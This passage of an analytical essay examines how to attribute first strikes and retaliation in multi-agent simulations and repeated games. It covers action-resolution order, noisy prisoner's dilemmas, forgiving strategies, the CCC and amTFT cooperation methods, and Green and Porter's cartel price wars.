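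The programmer can remove that advantage by working out every hit from the state at the start of the step, and only then disabling the targets. Both agents in the example end up disabled, and even a list of hits now shows two attacks. This works for shots because both agents can be hit, but not for two agents that want the same cell, because only one can have it.

Some conflicts over movement don't need a winner, though. In Flatland, a railway simulation used in a programming contest, a train could follow close behind another only if it had the higher number. Otherwise it had to leave an empty cell between them. A post on the contest's forum, *train close following*, reports that many entrants had built this quirk into their solutions before the organisers changed how the program resolved actions. After the change, trains moving at the same speed could follow each other closely in any order.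 If people writing solutions by hand can exploit an order of resolution, learning agents probably can too.

Shuffling the order at each step, as the Ray forum thread proposes, removes the bias between agents but still wrongly records each tie as one agent striking first. In the 100 episodes above, a random order would split the 40 ties about evenly, so each agent would appear to strike first about 50 times. The two copies would correctly look alike, but both would look less aggressive than they are, because each actually struck first, alone or tied, in 70 episodes. The rotating priority that Lamport suggests for networks would have the same effect here. The program also has to save the shuffled order with the other random draws so that episodes can be replayed.

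The shuffle should come after all the agents have chosen. If the program instead collects their choices one by one in a random order, it recreates the coin-toss game, and an agent that can tell how much time has passed may work out whether it is first. Many simulated agents can't measure time within a step, but agents that answer over a network might be able to.

In the forum thread, the original poster had considered sorting the list so that certain agents would get priority. Someone replied that those agents might be learning the same policy as before and merely getting the right order from the environment. An evaluator of aggression could likewise mistake the effect of being first in the list for a trait of agent 1.

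### Stepping the agents in sequence

Terry and colleagues prefer to remove simultaneous steps from the software. In their model, the Agent Environment Cycle, one agent receives an observation and acts, the state changes, and the next agent receives a new observation. Bob would see Alice standing in the square before he chose his move. Terry and colleagues argue that this rules out race conditions and matches how game code already works.

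Their model also helps to trace harm to its source. When all agents act together, each receives one total reward for the step. If two attackers each take 10 points from a victim in the same step, the victim's record shows a loss of 20 but not who caused it. When the agents act in sequence, the program can report each loss after the action that produced it. Terry and colleagues tested the effect of separating rewards this way in the chasing game *pursuit*, where the targets move at random after the pursuers but before the program awards points for a capture. Removing the part of the reward that came from the targets' moves raised the pursuers' total reward by 22% on average with one learning algorithm and 16% with another. This is good evidence that mixed rewards hamper learning, but not direct evidence about who attacked whom.

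The obvious objection is that showing Bob what Alice did gives the game an order that it did not have before. In the shoot-out, agent 1 now fires, agent 2 is disabled, and agent 2 never gets to choose. The log correctly shows that only agent 1 attacked, but the evaluator wanted to know whether each agent would attack unprovoked, and has learned nothing about agent 2. If the policies otherwise stay the same, the 100 episodes again give 70 first strikes to agent 1 and 30 to agent 2. These counts are now accurate, but the difference between the copies still comes entirely from who moves first. If agent 1 misses, agent 2 may see the shot and fire back within the same round, a reply that the lag rule had excluded. Terry and colleagues also expect behaviour to change, and write that in the Cleanup example the agent whose beam comes second would very likely choose differently if it saw the true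 state.

They also answer the objection by proving that their model can represent any simultaneous game. In the proof, the agents choose actions one at a time, and the program stores each action without carrying it out. Later agents' observations depend only on the original state, so these agents cannot see the stored actions. After all N agents have chosen, the program carries out the stored actions together in one further step. Terry and colleagues compare this to a card game in which the players lay their cards face down one after another and then turn them over at the same time.

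The proof shows that acting in sequence need not create an order. But storing the actions removes the new observation after each one, which was supposed to prevent race conditions. The program still has to resolve all the stored actions in the final step, and a programmer who writes that step as a loop can bring back the Cleanup bug. Sequential stepping with new observations is therefore right for games played in turns. For measuring first strikes in a simultaneous game, it is better to store the actions and then resolve them together, though the usual simultaneous interface would work just as well if it resolves them correctly.

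### Strikes that fail

Even when only one agent fires, the target may be unable to tell that it was fired at. Meulemans and colleagues use a small game, CleanUp-lite, in which two agents share a 5 × 4 grid with a river on one side and apples on the other. An agent can zap the other from up to two cells away. The zap succeeds with probability 0.9 and freezes the target for 5 steps, during which it cannot be zapped again. Each agent sees the whole grid, both positions, and whether either agent is frozen, but not which action the other agent chose.

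A failed zap therefore appears in a log of actions, but the target can't distinguish it from doing nothing, because the attacker stays where it is in both cases. Suppose an agent within range is as likely to zap as to do nothing, and ignore moves into a wall. If the target sees that agent stand still and is not frozen itself, the probability that the target has just survived a zap is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09. This is too low, under any reasonable threshold, for the target to treat a neighbour that stands still as an attacker.

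Suppose that A tries to zap B at step 10 and fails, and that B successfully zaps A at step 12 to get at the apples. Under the log-order label, B's zap is a response, because the action log shows an earlier strike by A. Under the perception label, it is a first strike, because B had no sign of an attack. It is also a first strike under the counterfactual label, assuming that A's later behaviour doesn't depend on its memory of having fired. If A had done nothing at step 10, the state would have been the same, and B would have had the same observations and reasons to zap. Both agents struck first, so the log-order label is wrong about B. An evaluator who counts only freezes would make the opposite mistake, blaming B and overlooking A.

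The rules of CleanUp-lite do not specify what happens when both agents zap in the same step, but an evaluator with enough episodes could find out. If the program resolves both zaps together, then in ties where both agents are in range, both freeze 81% of the time, exactly one freezes 18% of the time, and neither freezes 1% of the time. If it resolves agent 1's zap first and cancels the zap of a frozen agent, then in those ties only agent 2 freezes 90% of the time, only agent 1 freezes 9% of the time, and neither freezes 1% of the time. A single tie in which both agents freeze would rule out the second version.

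## One misread move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player can fail to notice a real attack, as the target of a failed zap does, or retaliate for an attack that never happened. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one mistake of the second kind can start a fight that each player believes the other began.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of this game in the 1980s. In each round, both players got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Their combined score was therefore 6 if both cooperated, 5 if only one defected and 2 if both defected. Defecting always lowers the other player's score, so it counts as a strike.

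Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of Axelrod's tournaments. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving programs from the second tournament and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. But Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that the strategy requires perfect observation of the partner's behaviour.

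### A slip and a misreading

In *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a study of how states return to cooperation after a conflict, Herrera and Kydd (2023) trace the effect of a single error on two tit-for-tat players. Player 2 means to cooperate in round 2 but defects by mistake.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
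| Player 2 | cooperates | defects (error) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Points | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |

Player 1 copies the defection in round 3, while player 2 copies player 1's cooperation from round 2. From then on they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another error can restore cooperation if the player due to defect cooperates instead. If the player due to cooperate defects, both keep defecting and get 1 point each a round.

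Even rare errors do lasting damage. Suppose every move has the same small chance of turning into its opposite. Over a long enough game, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four possible outcomes, because the errors don't favour any of them. The players cooperate half the time and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. A lower error rate only delays this result.

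Player 2's mistake in round 2 is an execution error, or slip, meaning that the move itself goes wrong and both players see the result. Under all three labels, it is a first strike and all the later defections are responses. That order is right, but the labels don't show that nobody chose to start the fight. An evaluator can separate slips from choices by logging intended moves as well as actual ones, as Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber did in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an experiment discussed below.

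In a perception error, or misreading, a player makes the move they intended, but the other player believes it was a different move. Suppose both players cooperate in round 2, and player 1 mistakes player 2's move for a defection.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | What player 1 thinks player 2 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperated |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | defected (misreading) |
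| 3 | defects | cooperates | cooperated |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | defected |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | cooperated |

The players again take turns defecting, but now they disagree about who defected first. Player 1 remembers player 2 defecting in round 2 and its own reply in round 3. Player 2 remembers cooperating until player 1 defected without cause. Neither is lying, and neither can discover the misreading from the rest of the game. This assumes that player 1 can't see its points until the game is over, since 3 points in round 2 would have shown that player 2 cooperated. But an agent's own rewards can be a poor guide to its partner's behavior when the harm arrives late, as it does in the Fishery game.

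Player 1's defection in round 3 is a first strike under the log-order label. It is also one under the counterfactual label, because there is no earlier strike to remove. Under the perception label, the answer depends on how common defections are compared with misreadings. Suppose θ is 0.6 and player 1 misreads 1% of moves. If player 2 defects in 1% of rounds, an apparent defection is real with probability 0.5, which is below θ, so player 1's defection is a first strike. If player 2 defects in 4% of rounds, the probability is about 0.80, so it is a response.

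A complete log does not always settle such disputes. Herrera and Kydd give the example of the First World War, where the sequence of events is not seriously in doubt. The Allies held that Germany began the war because its armies were the first to cross a border. Germany considered Russia's mobilisation the decisive act. The two sides disagreed about which act counted as a defection.

### Contrite tit-for-tat

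A player who has defected by mistake can stop the fight by accepting the punishment. Contrite tit-for-tat, which Herrera and Kydd trace to the economist Robert Sugden (1986), does this by tracking each player's "standing". Both players start in good standing. A player loses it by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. A defection is justified only if the player who defects is in good standing and the other is not. Contrite tit-for-tat defects only when defection is justified and cooperates otherwise.

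After a slip by player 2 in round 2, the rule works as follows.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | defects (slip) | player 1 good, player 2 bad |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | both good |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | both good |

An ordinary tit-for-tat player would retaliate in round 4 for player 1's defection in round 3. Player 2 doesn't, because it knows that its own defection in round 2 justified player 1's. Each player gets 5 points over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6, and then cooperation resumes.

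The anthropologist Robert Boyd analysed the rule in 1989. As Fudenberg and colleagues note, he found that errors allow cooperative strategies to be evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population using them can resist invasion by other strategies. Uncooperative strategies can also be stable in his model, so errors don't guarantee cooperation.

Contrition requires the players to agree about who is in bad standing. After a misreading they disagree, because each keeps its own record of standing. Suppose again that both cooperate in round 2, but player 1 misreads player 2's move as a defection.

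| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's account afterwards | Player 2's account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | player 2 in bad standing | both good |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | both good | player 1 in bad standing |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | player 2 in bad standing | both good |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | both good | player 1 in bad standing |

In round 3, player 2 cooperates because it knows of no quarrel, and player 1 takes this as an apology. Player 1 then considers the matter settled, but its attack in that round looked unprovoked to player 2, who retaliates in round 4. Player 1 sees this as a new offence. The moves are the same as under ordinary tit-for-tat.

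If a player then misreads cooperation as defection again, each player considers itself in good standing and the other in bad standing. Both defect, believing they are justified, and neither will cooperate until the other does. Herrera and Kydd describe this deadlock, in which each side waits for an apology that the other sees no reason to give. A public record of past play would help only if both players accepted it as accurate.

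### Generous tit-for-tat

A player using generous tit-for-tat doesn't need to know who defected first. The player always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and still cooperates with some probability p after the other player defects. p has to be low enough that opponents can't profit by defecting.

*Overview of strategies*, the documentation of the Axelrod-Python software library, gives the formula

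p = min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P))

T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5 here), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating against a defector (0). Each term rules out one way of exploiting the strategy in a long game.

- An opponent might defect once and then go back to cooperating. It gains T − R = 2 points in the round in which it defects. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − p, which costs it R − S = 3 points. The defection doesn't pay if 2 ≤ 3(1 − p), so p can be at most 1/3.
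- An opponent might always defect. It then averages 5p + 1(1 − p) points a round, which is no more than the 3 points from cooperating if p is at most 1/2.

The lower limit is 1/3, so a generous player can forgive one defection in three. Grim (1996) also considers a version that forgives with this probability.

After an error between two generous players, there is a 1/3 chance of forgiveness at each turn, so they retaliate (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 times on average before one of them forgives. The average is the same for a slip and a misreading, because under this rule a player responds only to what they have just seen.

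Other rules also avoid long fights. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after seeing two defections in a row, so it ignores a single misreading. Win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, repeats its move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. After an error between two Pavlov players, both soon defect in the same round, and the low payoff makes both switch back to cooperation.

Herrera and Kydd designed a rule called Don't Look Back in Anger. A player following it retaliates after cooperating against a defection or seeing two defections in a row, with two exceptions. The player returns to cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection, and does not retaliate against a defection if it defected against a cooperator in the round before. In the misreading example, player 1 defects in round 3 and player 2 in round 4. Player 1 recalls that it gained in round 3 what it lost in round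 4, so it does not retaliate. Both players cooperate in round 5, though they still disagree about who defected first.

For each rule, the table shows how many points the two players lose between them, compared with a combined 6 a round, when both use the rule and make only one error. The last column gives the long-run average score of an opponent that defects in every round.

| Rule | Loss after a slip | Loss after a misreading | Points a round for a constant defector |
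|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 a round, without end | 1 a round, without end | 1 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 a round, without end | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, p = 1/3 | 3 on average | 2 on average | 2.33 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pavlov | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Don't Look Back in Anger | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |

Tit-for-two-tats looks best here, but it never retaliates against an opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating, which averages (5 + 3)/2 = 4 points per round. Pavlov does little to deter defection, since a constant defector earns as much against it as a cooperator would. Contrite tit-for-tat loses few points to slips and doesn't reward defectors, but it can't correct a misreading.

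### Tournaments with noise

Wu and Axelrod's *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) compares generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulation, in which strategies that score well become more common over time. Axelrod's *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (1993) describes a program that runs all 63 rules from his second tournament and lets the user set the amount of noise.

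Wu and Axelrod found that Pavlov was not robust and that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly. This fits the table, where contrite players lose fewer points after a slip than generous ones. But the noise in their study was random errors in carrying out a choice, so their result is good evidence for contrition only after slips, not when players disagree about what happened.

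Knight and colleagues added noise to the same 63 rules, giving each move a 1% chance of being the opposite of the one intended. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost its lead. One of the rules that overtook it, a program by Otto Borufsen, behaves much like tit-for-tat but has extra steps for escaping alternating defections and mutual defection. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because many original entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the noise.

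Herrera and Kydd ran an evolutionary tournament in which the players' perceptions could differ. Strategies that demanded atonement for past misdeeds did worse than those that didn't. Tit-for-two-tats and Don't Look Back in Anger were often among the most successful, along with a rule that retaliates after being exploited but cooperates again after one round of mutual defection. This tournament is more relevant to attribution than the ones with slips, because a player could be sure that the other had defected first and still be wrong.

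### Experiments with people

Fudenberg and colleagues tested how people respond to accidental moves. Their 384 participants played for money in a Harvard laboratory. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the other 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main sessions, each move had a 1/8 chance of turning into its opposite. The researchers also ran sessions with error rates of 1/16 and zero, where the benefit was 8 units. Participants learned when their own move had changed. They saw the other player's actual move but not the intended one.

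The researchers measured leniency as the share of players who kept cooperating immediately after their partner's first defection. When the benefit of cooperation was 8 units, this share was 42% without errors, 77% at an error rate of 1/16 and 66% at 1/8. The difference between 42% and 66% was only marginally significant. Players who had punished a partner were also more likely to return to cooperation when there were errors. 47% did so at an error rate of 1/16 and 32% at 1/8, compared with 19% without errors. Many participants wrote afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to error.

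That was often a reasonable guess. When the benefit was 8 units and the error rate was 1/8, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 23% of players always tried to defect. Suppose that the other 77% tried to cooperate until someone defected against them. If a partner defects in the first round, the probability that it was a slip is only about 0.32, because constant defectors are much more likely to open this way. The probability rises to 0.77 if the partner cooperated once before defecting, and to 0.96 after two rounds of cooperation. Leniency therefore makes more sense once the partner has cooperated.

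The researchers estimated which mix of 20 candidate strategies best explained the players' choices. With noise, about two thirds of players used strategies that looked back more than one round, compared with about a quarter without noise. Few used tit-for-tat, and none appeared to use Pavlov. Scores that look back only one round, like the troublemaking score, would misjudge many of these players.

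FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the experiment, and it succeeded. In a related study, *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise reduced people's cooperation when their partner played strict tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner could counteract this.

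The participants at Harvard never had to argue about the facts, because both players saw the same moves. Their leniency shows that people allow for accidents, but the experiment didn't test how they respond when the other player denies that anything happened.

### Cooperating without deciding who defected

Game theorists call monitoring public if all players see the same evidence about each move, as in the Harvard experiment, and private if each player has its own evidence, which the other can't see. Under private monitoring, a misreading is always possible, which creates a problem for any strategy that punishes defections. Suppose both players intend to cooperate as long as they see cooperation. A player who sees a defection should suspect that it has misread the move, and retaliating would only start a fight. But if players ignore apparent defections, defecting becomes profitable.

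In 2002 the economists Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed how players can sustain cooperation under private monitoring without solving this puzzle. Each player's strategy makes the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever has happened so far, so a player's best reply doesn't depend on its beliefs about who defected. Economists now call this a belief-free equilibrium.

Generous tit-for-tat needs only one change to have this property in a long game with the payoffs used here. First suppose that players never misread a move. Player 1 still always cooperates after seeing a cooperation. After seeing a defection, it still cooperates with probability 1/3 if it had cooperated itself, but now cooperates with probability 2/3 if it had defected.

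This works because player 2 earns 3 more points in the next round if player 1 cooperates instead of defecting.

- If player 1 is cooperating now, player 2 gains 2 points by defecting. This lowers the chance that player 1 cooperates next from 1 to 1/3, which costs 2/3 × 3 = 2 points.
- If player 1 is defecting now, player 2 gains 1 point by defecting. This lowers the chance from 1 to 2/3, which costs 1/3 × 3 = 1 point.

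The gain and the loss cancel in both cases, so player 2 averages 3 points whatever it does. For example, if it always defects, player 1 cooperates half the time and player 2 averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Every strategy is therefore a best reply to player 1's rule, including that rule itself, so two players who both use it are in equilibrium.

If each player misreads 1% of the other's moves, the two probabilities have to fall to about 0.32 and 0.66. Each player then averages about 2.98 points, compared with the 2.25 that tit-for-tat players average in the long run at the same error rate.

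But the players often punish without good evidence. After a long run of cooperation, player 2 will defect only if it has just misread player 1's move and decided to retaliate, which has a probability of about 0.01 × 0.68, or 0.007. The chance that player 1 misreads a cooperation is 0.01. When player 1 sees a defection, the probability that it really happened is therefore about 0.4, yet under the rule player 1 retaliates about two times in three. Under the perception label with a θ of 0.6, each of these retaliations counts as a first strike. The equilibrium keeps cooperation high even though most of the defections that players punish in this way never happened.

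An indifferent player also has no positive reason to retaliate at exactly the required rate. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) studied related equilibria in large populations whose members keep meeting new partners and see a few of each partner's past actions. They found that these equilibria break down if even a small fraction of the population follows fixed strategies regardless of payoff. In their model, always defecting is then the only stable outcome whenever defection gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, as it does here (2 points versus 1). They also cite experiments in which people's behaviour did not match belief-free equilibria. Their result does not directly cover two players who keep meeting each other, but it is a reason to doubt that real agents would settle into such an equilibrium on their own.

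## A harm that arrives late and unseen in the Fishery game

In Fishery, the lake game mentioned earlier, an agent never sees its partner, whereas players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma see each other's moves, even if they sometimes misread them. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed the game to test whether an agent can sustain cooperation when it can judge its partner only by its own rewards.

The lake is a grid of 5 × 10 cells. Each agent lives on one 5 × 5 half and sees nothing beyond it. Young fish appear at random on both sides, swim towards the other side and mature on the way. An agent catches a fish by walking over it, and gets 1 point for a young fish and 3 for a mature one. An agent that takes a young fish therefore gains 1 point and deprives its partner of up to 3. This is a hostile act because it does harm, but the partner can notice only that fewer fish arrive some time later. Because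 fish appear at random, the partner can't tell whether a missing fish was caught or never appeared.

The evidence soon disappears even from the offender's own view. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents had no memory, and methods that learn by estimating the value of each situation failed to teach them to cooperate. The researchers suspect this was because an agent without memory can't tell "I just ate the fish" from "I let the fish swim to my partner".

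This example uses a simplified lake with invented numbers to show the incentives. One young fish appears on each side every ten steps on average, and agents catch every fish they go for. The table gives the average points per ten steps, the agent's first and the partner's second.

| | Partner leaves young fish | Partner takes young fish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves young fish | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent takes young fish | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

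These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but each "move" now takes many steps and the other player never sees it.

### Judging a partner by one's own total

Peysakhovich and Lerer call their method consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) because the agent decides whether to cooperate based on the consequences it has experienced. It has four steps.

1. The designer trains two policies by letting agents play each other. Agents rewarded only for their own catch learn a selfish policy, and agents rewarded for both catches learn a cooperative one.
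2. The agent simulates games between two cooperators, and games between a cooperator and a selfish partner. It records the cooperator's running total at each step.
3. For each step it sets a threshold, T = (1 − α)R_CC + αR_CD. R_CC is a low percentile, q, of the totals from games between two cooperators, which allows for bad luck. R_CD is the average total against a selfish partner. A higher α makes the agent more lenient.
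4. In the real game, the agent follows the cooperative policy while its own total is above T and the selfish policy when it is below.

In their Fishery example, q is 0.1 and α is 0.05. We apply these settings to the simplified lake, assuming that a young fish appears on each side with probability 0.1 per step and that crossing takes no time. After 100 steps, a cooperator with a cooperative partner has caught 10 mature fish on average, and the tenth percentile is 6 fish, so R_CC is 18 points. With a selfish partner it has caught nothing, so R_CD is 0. The threshold is 0.95 × 18 + 0.05 × 0 = 17.1. An agent with six fish (18 points) therefore keeps cooperating, while an agent with five (15 points) starts taking young fish.

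Turning selfish also helps the agent's total recover. Against a cooperative partner, the agent earns 4 points per ten steps instead of 3, so its total eventually rises back above the threshold and it cooperates again. A partner can speed this up by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". But if the agent was just unlucky, an innocent partner loses fish during the recovery.

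Two agents that both use the rule could get stuck below the threshold. In the simplified lake, once both totals fall below it, each agent earns 1 point per ten steps while the threshold rises by more than 2, so neither total catches up. This can't have happened often in the real Fishery, where CCC agents earned high rewards together.

### What the theorem guarantees

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two results about the long run, with the threshold expressed as an average reward per step.

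- If the partner always cooperates, both agents' average rewards approach what two cooperators would earn.
- If the partner's behaviour holds the agent's average below the threshold, the partner averages no more than it would if both were selfish, which is less than it would get from mutual cooperation.

The proof assumes that the game is ergodic in its rewards, meaning that any pair of policies produces a definite long-run rate of reward, whatever state the game starts in. This assumption would fail if overfishing could empty the lake for good. One early raid could then keep the victim's average reward low forever, and the victim would keep punishing a partner that had long since reformed.

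A second assumption is that an agent facing a cooperator never loses by alternating between cooperation and selfish play. Peysakhovich and Lerer give a counterexample in which an agent cooperates by walking to the left side of a room and defects by walking to the right. An agent that keeps switching between the two stays in the middle and earns nothing. They make the agent switch less often by using a lower threshold for turning selfish than for returning to cooperation.

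Under the second guarantee, small thefts can go unpunished in the long run. With α at 0.05, the long-run threshold in the simplified lake is 95% of what a cooperator normally earns. A partner that takes one young fish in 25 keeps the agent's average above that threshold, even though every such catch is a hostile act.

### False accusations and missed defections

For the Fishery experiments, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents under the two reward schemes, then ran 22 matchups between CCC agents and partners that either always cooperated or always defected. The CCC agents kept cooperating with the cooperators and quickly stopped the defectors from fully exploiting them. In a tournament of 1,000-step games between policies drawn at random from the pool, CCC also gave its partners a reason to cooperate.

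This is good evidence that the rule separates the two extremes, even with partners the agents had not trained against. Partners that steal only some of the fish are harder to detect. The next table compares three settings in the simplified lake at step 100. The "poacher" takes half the young fish on its side.

| Setting | Mature fish the agent needs | Chance of accusing a cooperator | Chance of missing the poacher |
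|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5, α = 0.05 | 10 | 45% | 3% |
| q = 0.1, α = 0.05 | 6 | 6% | 38% |
| q = 0.1, α = 0.4 | 4 | 1% | 74% |

No setting makes both mistakes rare after only 100 steps. Waiting helps because, under the middle setting, the agent needs 84 fish by step 1,000 and the poacher leaves it about 50. But the table's percentages for cooperators apply to a single check. The agent checks at every step, so a false accusation at some point in the game is more likely than those percentages indicate.

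Whether a mistaken punishment counts as a first strike under the perception label depends on how common poachers are. An agent with exactly five fish at step 100 has just fallen below the middle threshold. If half of all partners are poachers and the rest cooperate, the probability that it faces a poacher is about 0.84, and its theft of young fish counts as a response at θ = 0.6. If only one partner in ten is a poacher, the probability is about 0.37, and the same theft counts as a first strike. The CCC threshold is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common each kind of partner is.

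### When the harm began

A low total doesn't show when the harm started, and a long period of cooperation can hide a recent attack. If the partner takes every young fish from the first step, the agent's total stays at 0, and under the middle setting the threshold rises above 0 at step 22. If the partner cooperates for 500 steps before it starts taking every fish, the agent has 150 points by then with average luck, and the threshold doesn't overtake that total until about step 620. The agent needs 22 steps to react to the first partner and about 120 to react to the second, though both steal at the same rate.

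An agent that had been slightly unlucky throughout could have 150 points at step 620, the same total as the agent whose partner turned on it at step 500. CCC would prescribe the same response for both.

The evaluator's log contains the date of each theft. If the log lists every catch, the log-order label is correct as long as the evaluator counts catching a young fish as a strike. If the log lists only rewards, it shows the thief gaining 1 point but nothing for the victim, and the first visible change in the victim's behaviour is its own retaliation.

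### Harm that depends on luck

The risky version of Pong described earlier makes the consequences of an attack harder to read. If each point scored against the opponent has probability p = 0.1 of causing a loss, ten hostile points in a row cause no loss with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the ordinary game, the opponent loses 2 on every point, so the same ten points would cause a loss of 20. An accident can also look like an attack in the risky version, since a single accidental point may cause a loss of 20, as much as ten deliberate points in the ordinary game.

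Peysakhovich and Lerer compared CCC with a forward-looking method that they had developed earlier. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, call it approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), because it adapts tit-for-tat to games in which cooperation is a long sequence of actions. The agent watches each action of its partner. If the action differs from what the cooperative policy would have chosen, the agent simulates the game from that point in two ways, once with the actual action and once with the cooperative one. Both players cooperate from then on in both simulations. The difference in the partner's reward is its "debit" for that step:

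D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_C)

Here s is the current state, a the partner's action, a_C the cooperative action, and Q the partner's expected total reward. The agent adds up the debits, and when the sum passes a threshold, it plays selfishly for k turns and then returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than it gained.

The results below are for Pong games of fixed length, with p = 0.1 and 1,000 steps in the risky version. The last column shows how much more a partner earned by always cooperating than by always defecting, so a negative number means defecting earned more.

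| Game and method | Reward against its own kind | Reward against a defector, relative to a selfish agent's | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary, amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky, CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky, amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did about as well as amTFT with far less computation. In the risky game, defectors exploited CCC agents, while amTFT still made cooperation the better choice. But amTFT agents did worse with each other than in the ordinary game. One likely reason is that the simulated rewards vary so much that the agents sometimes wrongly conclude that their partner has defected. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that amTFT needs large batches of simulations in the risky game.

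An agent can see an action and still misclassify it. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a version of Grim Trigger that responded to any departure from the expected cooperative action. In Coins, a game in which players should collect only coins of their own colour, two such agents averaged 2 points each, compared with 63 for two amTFT agents and 68 for two pure cooperators. There are many harmless ways to walk to a coin, and the grim rule treated each unexpected one as a defection. amTFT adds no debit for an action that doesn't change the partner's expected reward.

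The debit measures what the partner gains rather than what the victim loses, so a player that destroyed the other's property for no benefit would add nothing to its debit. The method is therefore suited to catching cheats, but it could miss an attack made out of spite. An agent in Fishery also cannot use it, because it requires seeing the partner's actions.

### Whether the harm was meant

Peysakhovich and Lerer describe amTFT as intention-based because it uses an act's expected consequences rather than its actual outcome. Expected consequences are only indirect evidence of intention, though, because a clumsy Pong player that scores by accident builds up the same debit as one that scores on purpose.

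They illustrate the difference with an experiment by Cushman and colleagues (2009), in which one person divided money with another by choosing one of two dice to roll. One die usually produced an equal split, and the other an unequal one. A CCC agent would blame anyone whose roll came out unequal, even if they had chosen the fair die. An agent that judged intentions would look only at the choice of die. Human participants relied heavily on the outcome of the roll, so people make some of the same mistakes as CCC.

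### Price wars that nobody started

Bad luck can trigger punishment even when everyone knows that nobody cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high. No firm can see how much the others produce, but all of them see the market price, which depends on total production and random changes in demand.

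The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, every firm raises production to the level it would choose without a cartel, and profits fall for everyone. After a fixed period the firms go back to limiting production.

In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms can work this out, but they still fight, because otherwise cheating would pay. Suppose a price war costs each firm 40 units of profit, and overproducing for one week raises the chance of a war from 2.5% to 5%. Cheating then costs 0.025 × 40 = 1 unit of expected profit, so a firm has no reason to cheat for a gain of less than 1. If the firms forgave every price fall they knew to be innocent, cheating would cost nothing and the agreement would collapse.

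Green and Porter give an example in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks. Normal periods then last 40 weeks on average, so there is about one war a year, and the firms spend a fifth of their time punishing each other even though none of them cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. Green and Porter consider that industry a plausible example of their model, though they acknowledge that the model's assumptions are restrictive.

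In the first of these wars, every firm's extra production is a first strike under all three labels, because no firm has harmed another before, none has reason to believe otherwise, and there is no earlier strike to remove from a replay. The firms also act in the same period, so their strikes are tied, and either all of them started the war or none did.

In Green and Porter's model, price wars keep the cartel together. They explain that outside observers usually misread a sharp fall in prices followed by a recovery as a sign that a cartel had broken down or that established firms were fighting off a newcomer. Some argued that governments had no need to intervene in these markets because competition was already defeating the cartels.

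The cartel's punishment falls on every member. Green and Porter assume that the firms could not punish a suspect alone even if they had one, because each firm controls only its own output. A CCC agent that shared a lake with several others would have a similar problem, since its total would fall by the same amount whichever neighbour took the fish. It would need some other way to choose among the suspects.

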